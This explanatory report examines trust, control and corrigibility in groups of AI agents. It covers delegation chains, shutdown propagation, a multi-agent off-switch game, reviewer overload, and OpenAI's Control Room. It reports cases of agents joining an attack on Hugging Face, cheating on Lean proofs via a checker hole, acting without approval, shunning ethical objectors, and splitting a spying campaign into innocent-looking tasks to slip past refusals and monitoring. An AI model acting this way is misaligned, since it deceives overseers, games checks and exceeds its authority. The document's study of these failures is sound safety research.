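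Reid and colleagues recommend tying each agent to a verified principal. If fifty favourable reviews all come from agents with the same principal, other agents can then disregard them. This would also make it harder to escape a bad record by changing names. However, honest people would lose some anonymity, and everyone would have to rely on whoever verifies the principals.

A buyer can also limit its potential losses. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a reputation score alone does not limit the size of a payment. It proposes capping payments to a seller based on how much trust honest agents have extended to the seller and its associates, so that creating more fake associates does not raise the cap.

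### From A through B to C

Tasks often pass through several agents. Suppose the café's agent orders chairs from a furniture shop's agent, which hires a courier's agent to deliver them. The café's agent has good reason to trust the shop to sell sound chairs, and the shop trusts the courier. This does not mean the café's agent should trust the courier, because trust concerns a particular task, and a shop that sells sound chairs may be bad at choosing couriers. The shop may also have trusted the courier only with cheap goods, or only because its insurance covers the losses.

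Agents can use cryptography to prove that they are running the software they should, but these proofs alone don't establish that trust carries from one agent to the next. If agent A has checked B's proof and B has checked C's, whether the user can rely on C still depends on what the proofs cover and on whether B had authority to vouch for other agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such proofs, treats this as an open problem.

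Some systems score trust numerically and lower the score as the chain of recommendations gets longer. *NostrAgent* (2026) proposes a network in which agents recommend each other with a confidence between 0 and 1. The score for a chain is the product of its confidences, halved once for every link, and chains of more than four links do not count. If every confidence is 0.9, a direct recommendation scores 0.45, a chain of two links 0.20 and a chain of four 0.04.

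The halving is a sensible precaution, but the rule for combining chains assumes that they are independent. Three separate chains of two links score

1 − (1 − 0.2025)³ = 0.49

which is more than a direct recommendation. If all three recommenders relied on the same test of the agent, they have supplied much less evidence than the score suggests. The paper derives a limit on the error this can cause. It also allows only positive recommendations, to prevent agents from sabotaging rivals, so an honest agent can withdraw its support but cannot publish a warning.

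Instructions can also degrade as they pass from agent to agent. The café owner may have asked for delivery on Thursday before opening time, when someone is there to let the courier in. If the shop's agent passes on only "twelve chairs, Thursday", the courier may leave them on the pavement at midnight. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which every action comes from a properly identified agent but no longer matches what the user authorised. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents tend to carry out any request that does not break an obvious rule. They want agents to question requests that seem safe but are unclear in context.

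One response is to design the chain so that it depends less on trust. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control any agent's model, and proposes limits at every link, much like those in NIST's principles. These limits reduce the damage the courier's agent can do, but they don't ensure that the courier arrives on time.

Records can also help an agent trace where a report came from. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes signed records of what each agent produced and who delegated to whom. With these, an agent could discover that three colleagues had all asked the same subagent, and count their answers as one. It might still miss a common source, such as a web page that three different subagents had read. The records also depend on the software that signs them, and a signature doesn't show that the signed content is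 true.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that A should monitor how well B monitors C. In the example, the shop's agent would check the courier's work, sign a report on it and send the report to the café's agent. The shop has an interest in a favourable report, so an outside body would need to certify its checks. If the chairs never arrive, the café claims against the shop, even if the courier is at fault, and the shop claims against the courier.

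For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They have not tested this, and an agent has no money of its own, so the liability would fall on its owner. A shop that had to pay for every failure further down would have good reason to choose its courier carefully and to forbid the courier's agent from passing the job on.

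## Control: who can direct, limit and stop a group of agents

The furniture shop can choose a careful courier, but only the courier can rewrite its agent's instructions or switch the agent off. Control over agents means having the power to direct them, use permissions to limit what they can do, stop them, and hold someone answerable for the results. The owner of a single agent normally has all four powers, but even someone who owns every agent in a group can lose some of these powers.

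### The four powers inside one insurer

Suppose an insurer uses a group of agents to handle storm damage claims. An intake agent turns customers' letters and photographs into records, an assessment agent compares each record with the policy, a payment agent sends the money, and a correspondence agent writes to the customer. An orchestrator assigns the work, and a claims manager is in charge of the whole group.

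The manager tells the orchestrator to pay claims under £2,000 quickly, but to hold any from one flooded town until a surveyor has reported. A single agent would have the full instruction in its history. Here the orchestrator shortens it, as the shop's agent did with the café's delivery instructions, and the payment agent receives only the part about paying quickly. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over work on a structured form instead of in free text, so that an agent that finds an empty field stops and asks. This would help here only if the form had a field for exceptions. The first hand-off probably deserves the most checking. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

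Correcting a group can be harder than instructing it. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the public experiment AI Village when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Newer models might have accepted the correction sooner. But anyone who directs a group also has to correct its shared files, because agents will keep finding the old claim there.

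Permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. The insurer's intake agent can read bank details but cannot contact anyone outside the company, while the correspondence agent can send emails but cannot open the bank records. If the intake agent copies the details into notes that the correspondence agent can read, the correspondence agent can email them to a stranger. The manager therefore has to consider what the group could do with its combined permissions.

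An agent that lacks a permission can also ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf. The assessment agent, for example, cannot send money, but it can ask the payment agent to. If the payment agent does so, it becomes a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority at another's request. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent check what its principal currently authorises before every sensitive action. In their example, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is in the middle of a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

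The harness can stop a single agent by ending its loop. But if the manager stops an orchestrator, the agents it started may keep running unsupervised. The shutdown order has to pass from each agent to the agents it started, and some may not receive it. If each of 10,000 agents has a 99.9% chance of receiving the order, about ten will keep running. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping the number of agents and giving each a limited lifespan. A limited lifespan works even when the order doesn't reach an agent, because the agent stops unless something renews its permission to run.

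It can also be hard to say who caused a harm. Suppose the intake agent marks claims with blurred photographs as uncertain, the assessment agent ranks uncertain claims below clear ones, and the orchestrator sends surveyors to the highest-ranked claims. Each step is reasonable, but a customer whose old phone takes blurred photographs waits five months for a new roof. Reid and colleagues explain that an investigation of such a case can fail because the records are incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to find in them, or because there was no decisive step. Better records help with the first two problems. For the third, the insurer can decide in advance that the claims manager is responsible for long delays, whichever agents contributed.

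### The same claims under three kinds of governance

All these failures occurred inside one company, which could repair them by itself. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, the first of three tiers they define by the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents. They give claims processing as an example in every tier, so we can use the insurer's system to compare the tiers.

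The second tier is federated governance, in which several organisations run agents under shared rules. Suppose the insurer joins a platform where its agents request quotes from roofers' agents and book repairs. It can no longer instruct every agent involved, so it has to rely on agreed terms. Agents may interpret even a structured form differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent as 18 crates on 3 July.

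The insurer can stop its own agents at any time, and the platform can suspend a roofer's agents. Neither can undo a booking once the roofer has bought the slates, so the platform's rules might include a cooling-off period. Each company has records of only its own agents' actions. After a dispute, an investigator can combine these records if the platform gives every agent a verified identity and each company signs its own records.

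Sharing power in this way is not necessarily dangerous. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework.

The third tier is the open environment, where no common authority exists. Here the insurer accepts claims from any customer's agent, including home-made ones whose owners it cannot identify. It keeps its powers over its own agents but has none over the others. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading in a crash. An equivalent for agents would have to work across many marketplaces, registries and identity services, and Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought their operators together to build one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone else's business.

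| Power | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The insurer can instruct every agent | It instructs its own agents and relies on agreed terms for the rest | It instructs only its own agents |
| Limit | It sets every permission | It sets its own agents' permissions, and the platform can restrict everyone's | It can restrict only its own agents and what they accept from others |
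| Stop | It can halt the whole system | It can halt its own agents, and the platform can suspend the others | Nobody can halt the whole system |
| Hold answerable | It can name a manager for every agent | Contracts and joined records can identify the company responsible | The owner of the other agent may be unknown |

Accountability may be weakest in the third tier. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

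An organisation may also enter the third tier by accident. Reid and colleagues say that organisations cross into a tier by choosing to operate there, but they warn that a system built for human customers changes when a customer starts using an agent. The insurer may not notice, because the agent can fill in the same web form. A cautious insurer could limit its intake agent to turning documents into records and have staff approve payments. This protects the insurer's money, but claims will take longer and the agent will be less useful.

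### When agents that each accept correction form a group that does not

The power to direct, limit and stop agents depends on rules, software and contracts, but also on whether agents accept correction when they could avoid it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows authorised people to correct it or shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents need not be corrigible as a group.

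In their model, each agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. A single agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as the alternatives:

u(wait) ≥ max{u(act), u(off)}

An agent in a group is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without random choices, waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off.

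In the simplest example, from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose cyber-defence agents detect a threat to undersea cables. The table gives the value of each choice to one country's agent, and the other agent faces the same choices.

| This agent's choice | Other agent acts | Other agent waits | Other agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
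| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other agent is off, an agent gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so each agent is corrigible on its own. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither gains by acting. But if an agent expects the other to act, it gets 2 for waiting and 3 for acting. Both acting is therefore a second equilibrium, which makes the group incorrigible by definition, even though both countries would be better off if both agents waited.

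Rivalry between the countries makes this outcome unsurprising, and Agrawal and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration. Their main model removes the rivalry. It has one human overseer, and every agent receives the same payoff as that person. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, and have fixed beliefs about the value of each action, which they know about each other. The human knows the true values but makes mistakes, approving an action of value u with probability

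e^(u/β) / (1 + e^(u/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If a single agent's estimate of the value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it will wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

A more uncertain agent gains more from a second opinion, so it waits for one in a wider range of cases. An error-prone overseer narrows that range.

Suppose two of the insurer's agents can each send someone to a damaged house, one a roofer and the other an electrician. Let σ and β both be £1,000, so the manager approves a visit worth £1,000 about 73% of the time and the limit for waiting is £500. Each agent expects its visit to be worth £400. An agent working alone would wait for the manager's decision, because waiting is worth about £434, which is more than the £400 it expects from acting at once. The benefit of letting the manager block a bad visit outweighs the risk that she blocks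 a good one.

Now suppose the two visits together save an extra £150 because the workers can share scaffolding. If the roofer's agent expects the electrician's agent to act without asking, sending the roofer adds £550, which is above the limit. Asking first would add only about £534, because the manager might refuse by mistake. The same is true for the electrician's agent, so it is an equilibrium for both to act without approval, even though neither agent has a goal that the manager does not share. (The paper's version of this example uses 0.4, 0.15 and 0.5, without units.)

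Without the £150, the value of both visits would be the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case a group of any size is corrigible if each member is. In another of their examples, two agents share an advertising budget, and each is hopeful about its own campaign and doubtful about the other's. An agent that waits for approval risks the manager running only the other campaign. The only equilibrium is then for both agents to launch without approval, although each would have waited if the other had been off.

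The proof rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often real groups fail. If each visit were worth £200, the shared scaffolding would raise its value only to £350, and the agents would still wait. The result also depends on human error, since waiting is never the worse choice when the manager always decides correctly. Agrawal and colleagues add that communication, or letting one agent move first, could make the problem better or worse. In practice, the harness can remove the choice by blocking the agents from sending anyone without the manager's approval.

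Earlier work raised doubts about simpler cases. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines one agent that learns what a person wants while helping her. It shows that small changes can make such an agent incorrigible if the two interact more than once, the person is not fully rational, or giving feedback has a downside for her. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) modelled two agents that can always ask for supervision, and worked out what an agent must believe about the human's rationality to keep asking when the other agent attacks it.

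### How much people can review

Overseers with too much to read are likely to make more mistakes. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof sent about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours:

2,700,000 / (88 × 3,600) ≈ 8.5 messages per second

If each message takes ten seconds to read, keeping up would require about 85 people reading at all times, or about 255 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reader would see about one message in 85, so a plan spread over several messages would probably be divided among several readers, who would have to coordinate to notice it.

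People also review less carefully as the volume grows. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who trust automated output too much, or who approve so many requests that they do so by reflex. In the insurer's example, if overwork doubled the manager's β to £2,000, the limit for waiting would fall to £250. Agents that expected £400 from a visit would then stop asking even when working alone.

Reviewers do not have to read everything, though. One person on duty could read a random 1% of the Navier–Stokes messages. If 300 messages concerned the same problem, that reader would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, but only a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous message that was sent only once. Sampling is therefore useful for finding habits but unreliable for preventing a single disastrous act.

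For such acts, requiring approval of the action makes more sense than reading the conversation around it. If one message in a thousand led to an action that needed approval, a swarm of this size would produce a request about every two minutes, which a small team could handle. Reid and colleagues recommend letting software decide on minor, reversible actions and leaving the serious ones to people. They also suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed the cap. To check that reviewers are still paying attention, a company can slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

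### Halting every agent at once

OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated investigators examine suspicious activity and aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A swarm as busy as the Navier–Stokes one would send about 30,000 messages in that hour. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the models it watches.

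By November, OpenAI had a faster way to carry out a halt. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes Control Room, a central system that gives every research job an identifier. Before a model returns any output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After someone halts the job, this check fails and the model's output stops within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions. Agents sending messages at the Navier–Stokes rate would send about 300 in 35 seconds.

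This design avoids the problem of the lost stop order because every copy of an agent needs permission to continue. Nobody has to find each copy or rely on an orchestrator to pass the message on. If Control Room breaks down, all model requests stop until it recovers. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

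The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to halt the job. People may take much longer to decide, so OpenAI also lets a monitor, another model, order a halt. This saves time but gives a model the power to interrupt legitimate work, and people have to answer for its mistakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) assigns some of that responsibility to people. Models need a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

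Control Room is a strong way to stop agents governed by a single organization. It works because OpenAI runs both the models and the computers they need. It covers only OpenAI's research systems, so it could not stop a roofer's agent running on another company's model. It also cannot recall a payment that an agent has already sent.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed training its models to accept human control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, published in September, that is meant to guide model development from 2027. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, the draft requires Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure.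 Microsoft planned to use the code in training after a six-week public consultation, so nobody can yet measure how well its models will follow it.

Such training could help where no central switch exists, because the model would behave the same way on anyone's computers. A model that accepted shutdown regardless of what it expected to gain would also differ from the agents studied by Agrawal and colleagues, which accept oversight only when they expect it to be worthwhile. But a rule against resisting shutdown does not necessarily require an agent to ask before acting. The roofer's and electrician's agents, for example, acted before the manager could refuse, without resisting anyone.

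An agent that accepts correction also has to recognise who may give it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. If an insurer's fraud-checking agent were submissive, a claimant's agent could end the check by telling it to stop. Legitimate authorities can also disagree, since an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and its user may all have some right to direct it. Somebody has to decide in advance whose orders take priority, and better engineering alone cannot settle that.

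Anderson warns that training agents to withstand exploitation by other agents may make them more attached to their current goals, and so harder for their legitimate overseers to correct.

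## Why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

Every agent in a group can be corrigible while the group is not, and the same is true of several other properties. Developers mostly test agents one at a time. They may find that an agent working alone refuses harmful requests, makes few mistakes and does not cheat. For some properties, they can safely infer from such results how a hundred of these agents will behave together, but for many others they cannot.

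### When a property composes

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever every member does. For a property P and a group G of agents A₁ to Aₙ, this means that

P(A₁) ∧ P(A₂) ∧ … ∧ P(Aₙ) ⇒ P(G)

holds for every such group. One counterexample is enough to show that a property does not compose. It does not show that groups usually lack the property, only that tests of the members can't guarantee it.

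A group of agents can carry out a harmful project even if each agent refuses harmful requests, because the parts of the project can look harmless. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude divide the campaign into innocent-looking tasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Because each task looked harmless, an agent that refuses everything it recognises as harmful could still have done its share, and Anthropic's monitoring failed for the same reason.

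Limits on how much each agent may do fail in a group because the amounts add up. If each of 50 agents may send a supplier's website 20 requests a minute, the website may receive 1,000 a minute. Whether an agent behaves well can also depend on what it has read. An agent that never cheats when it works alone might cheat after reading that twenty others have, and testing it alone can't reveal this.

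If every agent in a group obeys a ban on a particular kind of action, then under certain conditions the group obeys it too. Suppose no agent at an insurer ever sends a message to an address outside the company. Then the group never sends one either, because one of its agents would have to send it. The argument requires that the group can act only through its members, that each member obeys the ban whatever the others write to it, and that anyone can tell from a single action whether it breaks the ban.

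All three conditions can fail. If an agent saves a file in a folder that ordinary software copies to a supplier every night, data leaves the company even though no agent sent it. A model may break a rule when another agent argues with it, so it is safer for the harness to withhold the email tool. The ban is also too broad, because it would stop the insurer's agents from writing to customers. Under a narrower rule against sending out bank details, an agent could still send details hidden in another agent's notes.

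### Five reviewers who make the same mistake

A low error rate composes only if the agents make their mistakes separately. Suppose five agents review a proposed payment and the majority decides. Each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or 0.9%. If the five always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and four of the reviewers are useless. Testing each reviewer separately would give the same result in both cases, an error rate of 10%.

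Even a little overlap matters. Suppose that in a fraction s of cases all five reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and in the rest they err independently. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.1s + 0.009(1 − s)

which is about 1.8% when s is one tenth, or twice the rate for independent reviewers. Hiring a hundred reviewers instead of five would not bring it below 1%, because the shared errors would remain.

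The difference is greater if a payment goes through only when all five reviewers approve it. Independent reviewers would all miss one bad payment in 100,000, while identical reviewers would all miss one in ten.

Real agents can make very similar choices. In an early version of its fantasy game test, Anthropic started 30 copies of one model at once, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to have each member make something impressive, over half the members chose one of two kinds of program. They could have warned each other about problems, but those with similar projects hit similar failures.

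A duplicated branch name does little harm. Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Requesting often is sensible for one agent, but it stops working when every agent does it. People might also have crowded the queue, so this result is weaker evidence than the branch names that agents are unusually alike.

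Agents with similar incentives can also all avoid the same job. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three reward-seeking agents divide a project into three steps, with five rounds to claim them. The project failed if any step remained unclaimed. When the steps paid fairly similar rates, 4 of 12 runs failed. With one badly paid step, 2 of 3 runs failed, and with two, all 3 did. The agents knew that an unclaimed step would make the project fail, but each left the badly paid steps for someone else.

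Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models, but still to behave more alike than people. Similarity also changes the pattern of failures in a large group. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they are independent, about ten will misbehave each day, so their owner will soon notice and can prepare. If they all respond to the same trigger, none will misbehave on most days, and then all 10,000 will misbehave at once. Anderson calls this a "sudden turn" and recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family than the models in it.

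### Two agents and one flawed check

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a small example of reviewers with a shared blind spot. In February 2026, six agents ran on their own virtual machines with email accounts, memory files and the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts.

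Both agents recognised the email as a trick and refused to cooperate. To make sure, they asked the owner on Discord, and he confirmed that it was him. But if the email's story had been true, an impostor would have given the same answer. The agents then discussed their conclusions, and one praised their "good redundancy". Their conclusion was correct, but the second opinion added almost nothing because both agents relied on the same check.

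Bad instructions can also spread between agents. In another case from the study, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the Discord server, stored in a document that the researcher could edit. He later added instructions for Ash to get other agents to shut down, and Ash tried to. Ash also gave the link to other agents when they asked about the constitution, although nobody had told it to. The same openness was helpful elsewhere, when Doug taught Mira how to download research papers and the two worked out together why his method failed on her machine.

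Most of the eleven main cases involve a person attacking one agent, so they are better evidence about weak individual agents than about groups of sound ones. The researchers also ignored the security advice that comes with the agents' software. They were looking for failures, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

### The consultancy that stopped emailing its critics

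Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested composition more directly. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. Each task came from a real case in which a United States federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits. The real lender had done so through discriminatory loans.

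The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst, and emailed each other before one of them wrote the proposal. To keep the comparison fair, the single agent was given a list of the same roles and told to simulate their discussion. A language model then graded each proposal on its business value and its ethics. The criteria for ethics came from Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

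The organisations wrote better business proposals than single agents but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused the work more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. To check whether the grader was giving higher scores for cautious wording, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the organisations' 0.38. The raters were not ethicists, but their agreement with the grader makes it unlikely that wording alone explains the gap.

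The agents' records suggest two causes. The first is that some agents had narrow roles. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. In the organisations, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not. The second is that when an agent objected or refused to take part, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the final proposal came from the agents that had not objected.

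Review did not help much in the two software tasks either. One was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible, using data in which false stories were more popular. In one run, an agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may check less carefully when it can leave the matter to another. The other task was to develop a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care. The organisations found the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases.

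Across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, how the agents were arranged made little difference, but which model they used made a large difference. The table shows how much an organisation's average ethics score differed from a single agent's, with scores converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 |
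| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings. In the third, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than the older model both alone and in an organisation, so the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found a large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap with two OpenAI models. One of those, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even alone, which left less room for a group to do worse.

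These results are good evidence that ethical agents can form a group that behaves unethically, because one counterexample is enough to show it. They are much weaker evidence that today's organisations of agents behave worse than single agents, since even Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and Anthropic has since released newer models. A developer would have to test the organisation itself to find out.

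### Following the majority, or the expert

The critics in Shen and colleagues' consultancies lost because nobody listened to them. Agents can also give up a correct view when many others disagree, or when one respected colleague does. Huang and colleagues tested this in three experiments.

In the first, seven agents quickly gathered popular news coverage and three checked specialist sources. A summary agent then decided whether a story was true. The story was false, but it came from well-known outlets and had many readers. After five rounds, the summary agent called it true in 6 of 10 runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the summary agent was following the majority, but their figures don't support this well. In four of those six runs, more agents had called the story fake than true. The summary agent was wrong in two-thirds of runs whether the larger group of agents was right or wrong.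 The story's popularity may have swayed it instead.

The evidence from the second experiment is clearer. A new phone was overheating because of a software fault. Analysts who had read customers' reviews favoured slowing down the processor, while engineers who had examined the logs favoured repairing the software. The moderator chose the wrong remedy in 6 of 8 runs with seven analysts and three engineers, and in 1 of 8 with the numbers reversed. In four of the runs with an analyst majority, the moderator had first favoured the right remedy, and it switched to the wrong one every time.

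In the third experiment, five agents handled a medical case one after another. The second recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended a worse one. The fourth checked for errors such as allergies and wrong doses, and the fifth wrote the final plan. In ten runs, the final plan always followed the guidelines. Huang and colleagues then told the last two agents that the doctor was highly experienced, but also that experts can be wrong. In ten more runs, the final plan always followed the doctor's recommendation.

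A change from none in ten to ten in ten is not luck, although all the runs used the same clinical inputs. The designers had planted the bad advice, so not every member of the group was sound. The other members should have protected the group from that advice, but they failed to. The same two agents had rejected the doctor's plan in every run until someone described him as experienced.

### When other agents' behaviour becomes a reason

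In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Some of the agents cited the others' behaviour as a reason for their own. Anderson quotes one agent whose written reasoning for continuing included "peers doing it".

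Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the others find ways to cheat on their tests, and because they were generally inclined to help "peers". Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

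Anderson replies that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the others may have given it an excuse rather than a motive. Consistent with this, only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board. Many of those had received impossible tasks by mistake. The 90% figure therefore comes from agents that had already started to misbehave, and is weak evidence of how a well-behaved agent would respond to the same messages. OpenAI had also chosen models with a weakened tendency to refuse hacking requests.

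The self-sacrificing experiments are harder to explain this way, because an agent that cheats to pass its own test gains nothing by failing it. They suggest that the group did change what some agents were trying to achieve. But the agents recruiting volunteers looked for ones with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so the sacrifice was often small. Measuring the influence of peers properly would require giving similar agents the same opportunity to cheat, with and without messages from others.

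### How far a bad idea can spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of a related danger, ideas that cause the agents that adopt them to pass them on. They instructed one agent in a team of six coding agents to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people. A language model had rewritten these instructions over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected if its final memory file clearly promoted the idea.

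Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

Another experiment used a chain of agents that met in pairs and lost their histories after each meeting, keeping only their files. Here the messages asked agents to take actions such as running an unknown program or deleting a user's files. If an infected agent has a probability p of infecting each agent it meets, the message spreads through a large network when agents meet more than 1/p others on average. Agents that had copied the message into the file containing their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough for it to spread. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected the next agent only 17%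 of the time, so they would need about six meetings each.

The best defence was a paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the agents' instructions, warning of self-spreading ideas. It almost stopped infections, and it still worked after the researchers evolved new messages to defeat it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Ordinary messages also failed to spread on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention. The researchers call the danger real but currently limited.

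This is encouraging, but the planted ideas did nothing to help an agent with its work, whereas the message board offered the July agents a way to pass an otherwise impossible test. Huang and colleagues report that warnings often fail when the forbidden behaviour still benefits the agent, for example when sellers can profit by keeping prices high. A warning also has to describe the danger in advance. Anderson adds that the planted ideas might have spread weakly partly because it is hard to invent, in a laboratory, ideas that would spread naturally.

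### Cheats and whistleblowers

In an experiment published by Google DeepMind in September 2026, cheating spread among AI agents without anyone planting it. According to the technology site tbreak, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One agent found a hole in the program that checked the answers. The trick spread through the agents' shared library of useful findings, and within 27 minutes all the remaining problems had fake solutions.

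Of 100 DeepMind agents instructed not to cheat, 14% cheated anyway (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). The large honest majority was not enough to keep the group's results honest. If any member can submit an answer for the whole group, nearly all members may need to behave well.

Other agents opposed the cheating, although no person had alerted them to it. They examined the fake proofs, sent messages to the cheating agents, refused to continue with the task and filed complaints. In July, by contrast, no agent had tried to report or stop the others, as far as Anderson could tell in August. All 100 agents ran on one model, yet some cheated and others objected, so copies can still check each other in some circumstances. This limits what one can conclude from Anthropic's examples of sameness.

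The Next Web reports that the channels that spread the trick also let the other agents see it, and that cutting off communication would have removed this audit without preventing the cheating. The point about the audit is convincing, but the one about prevention seems too strong. Although an isolated agent could still have found the hole, the others would have had to find it for themselves.

The objectors failed to undo the damage because they lacked the tools, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) explains. They could complain about a fake proof but could not remove it. The honest agents might have protected the results if an objection had automatically suspended a solution until a sound checker or a person examined it. But dishonest agents could then have blocked genuine proofs by objecting to them, so someone would also have had to decide whose objections counted.

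## Does a larger model make agents trustworthy? The argument premise by premise

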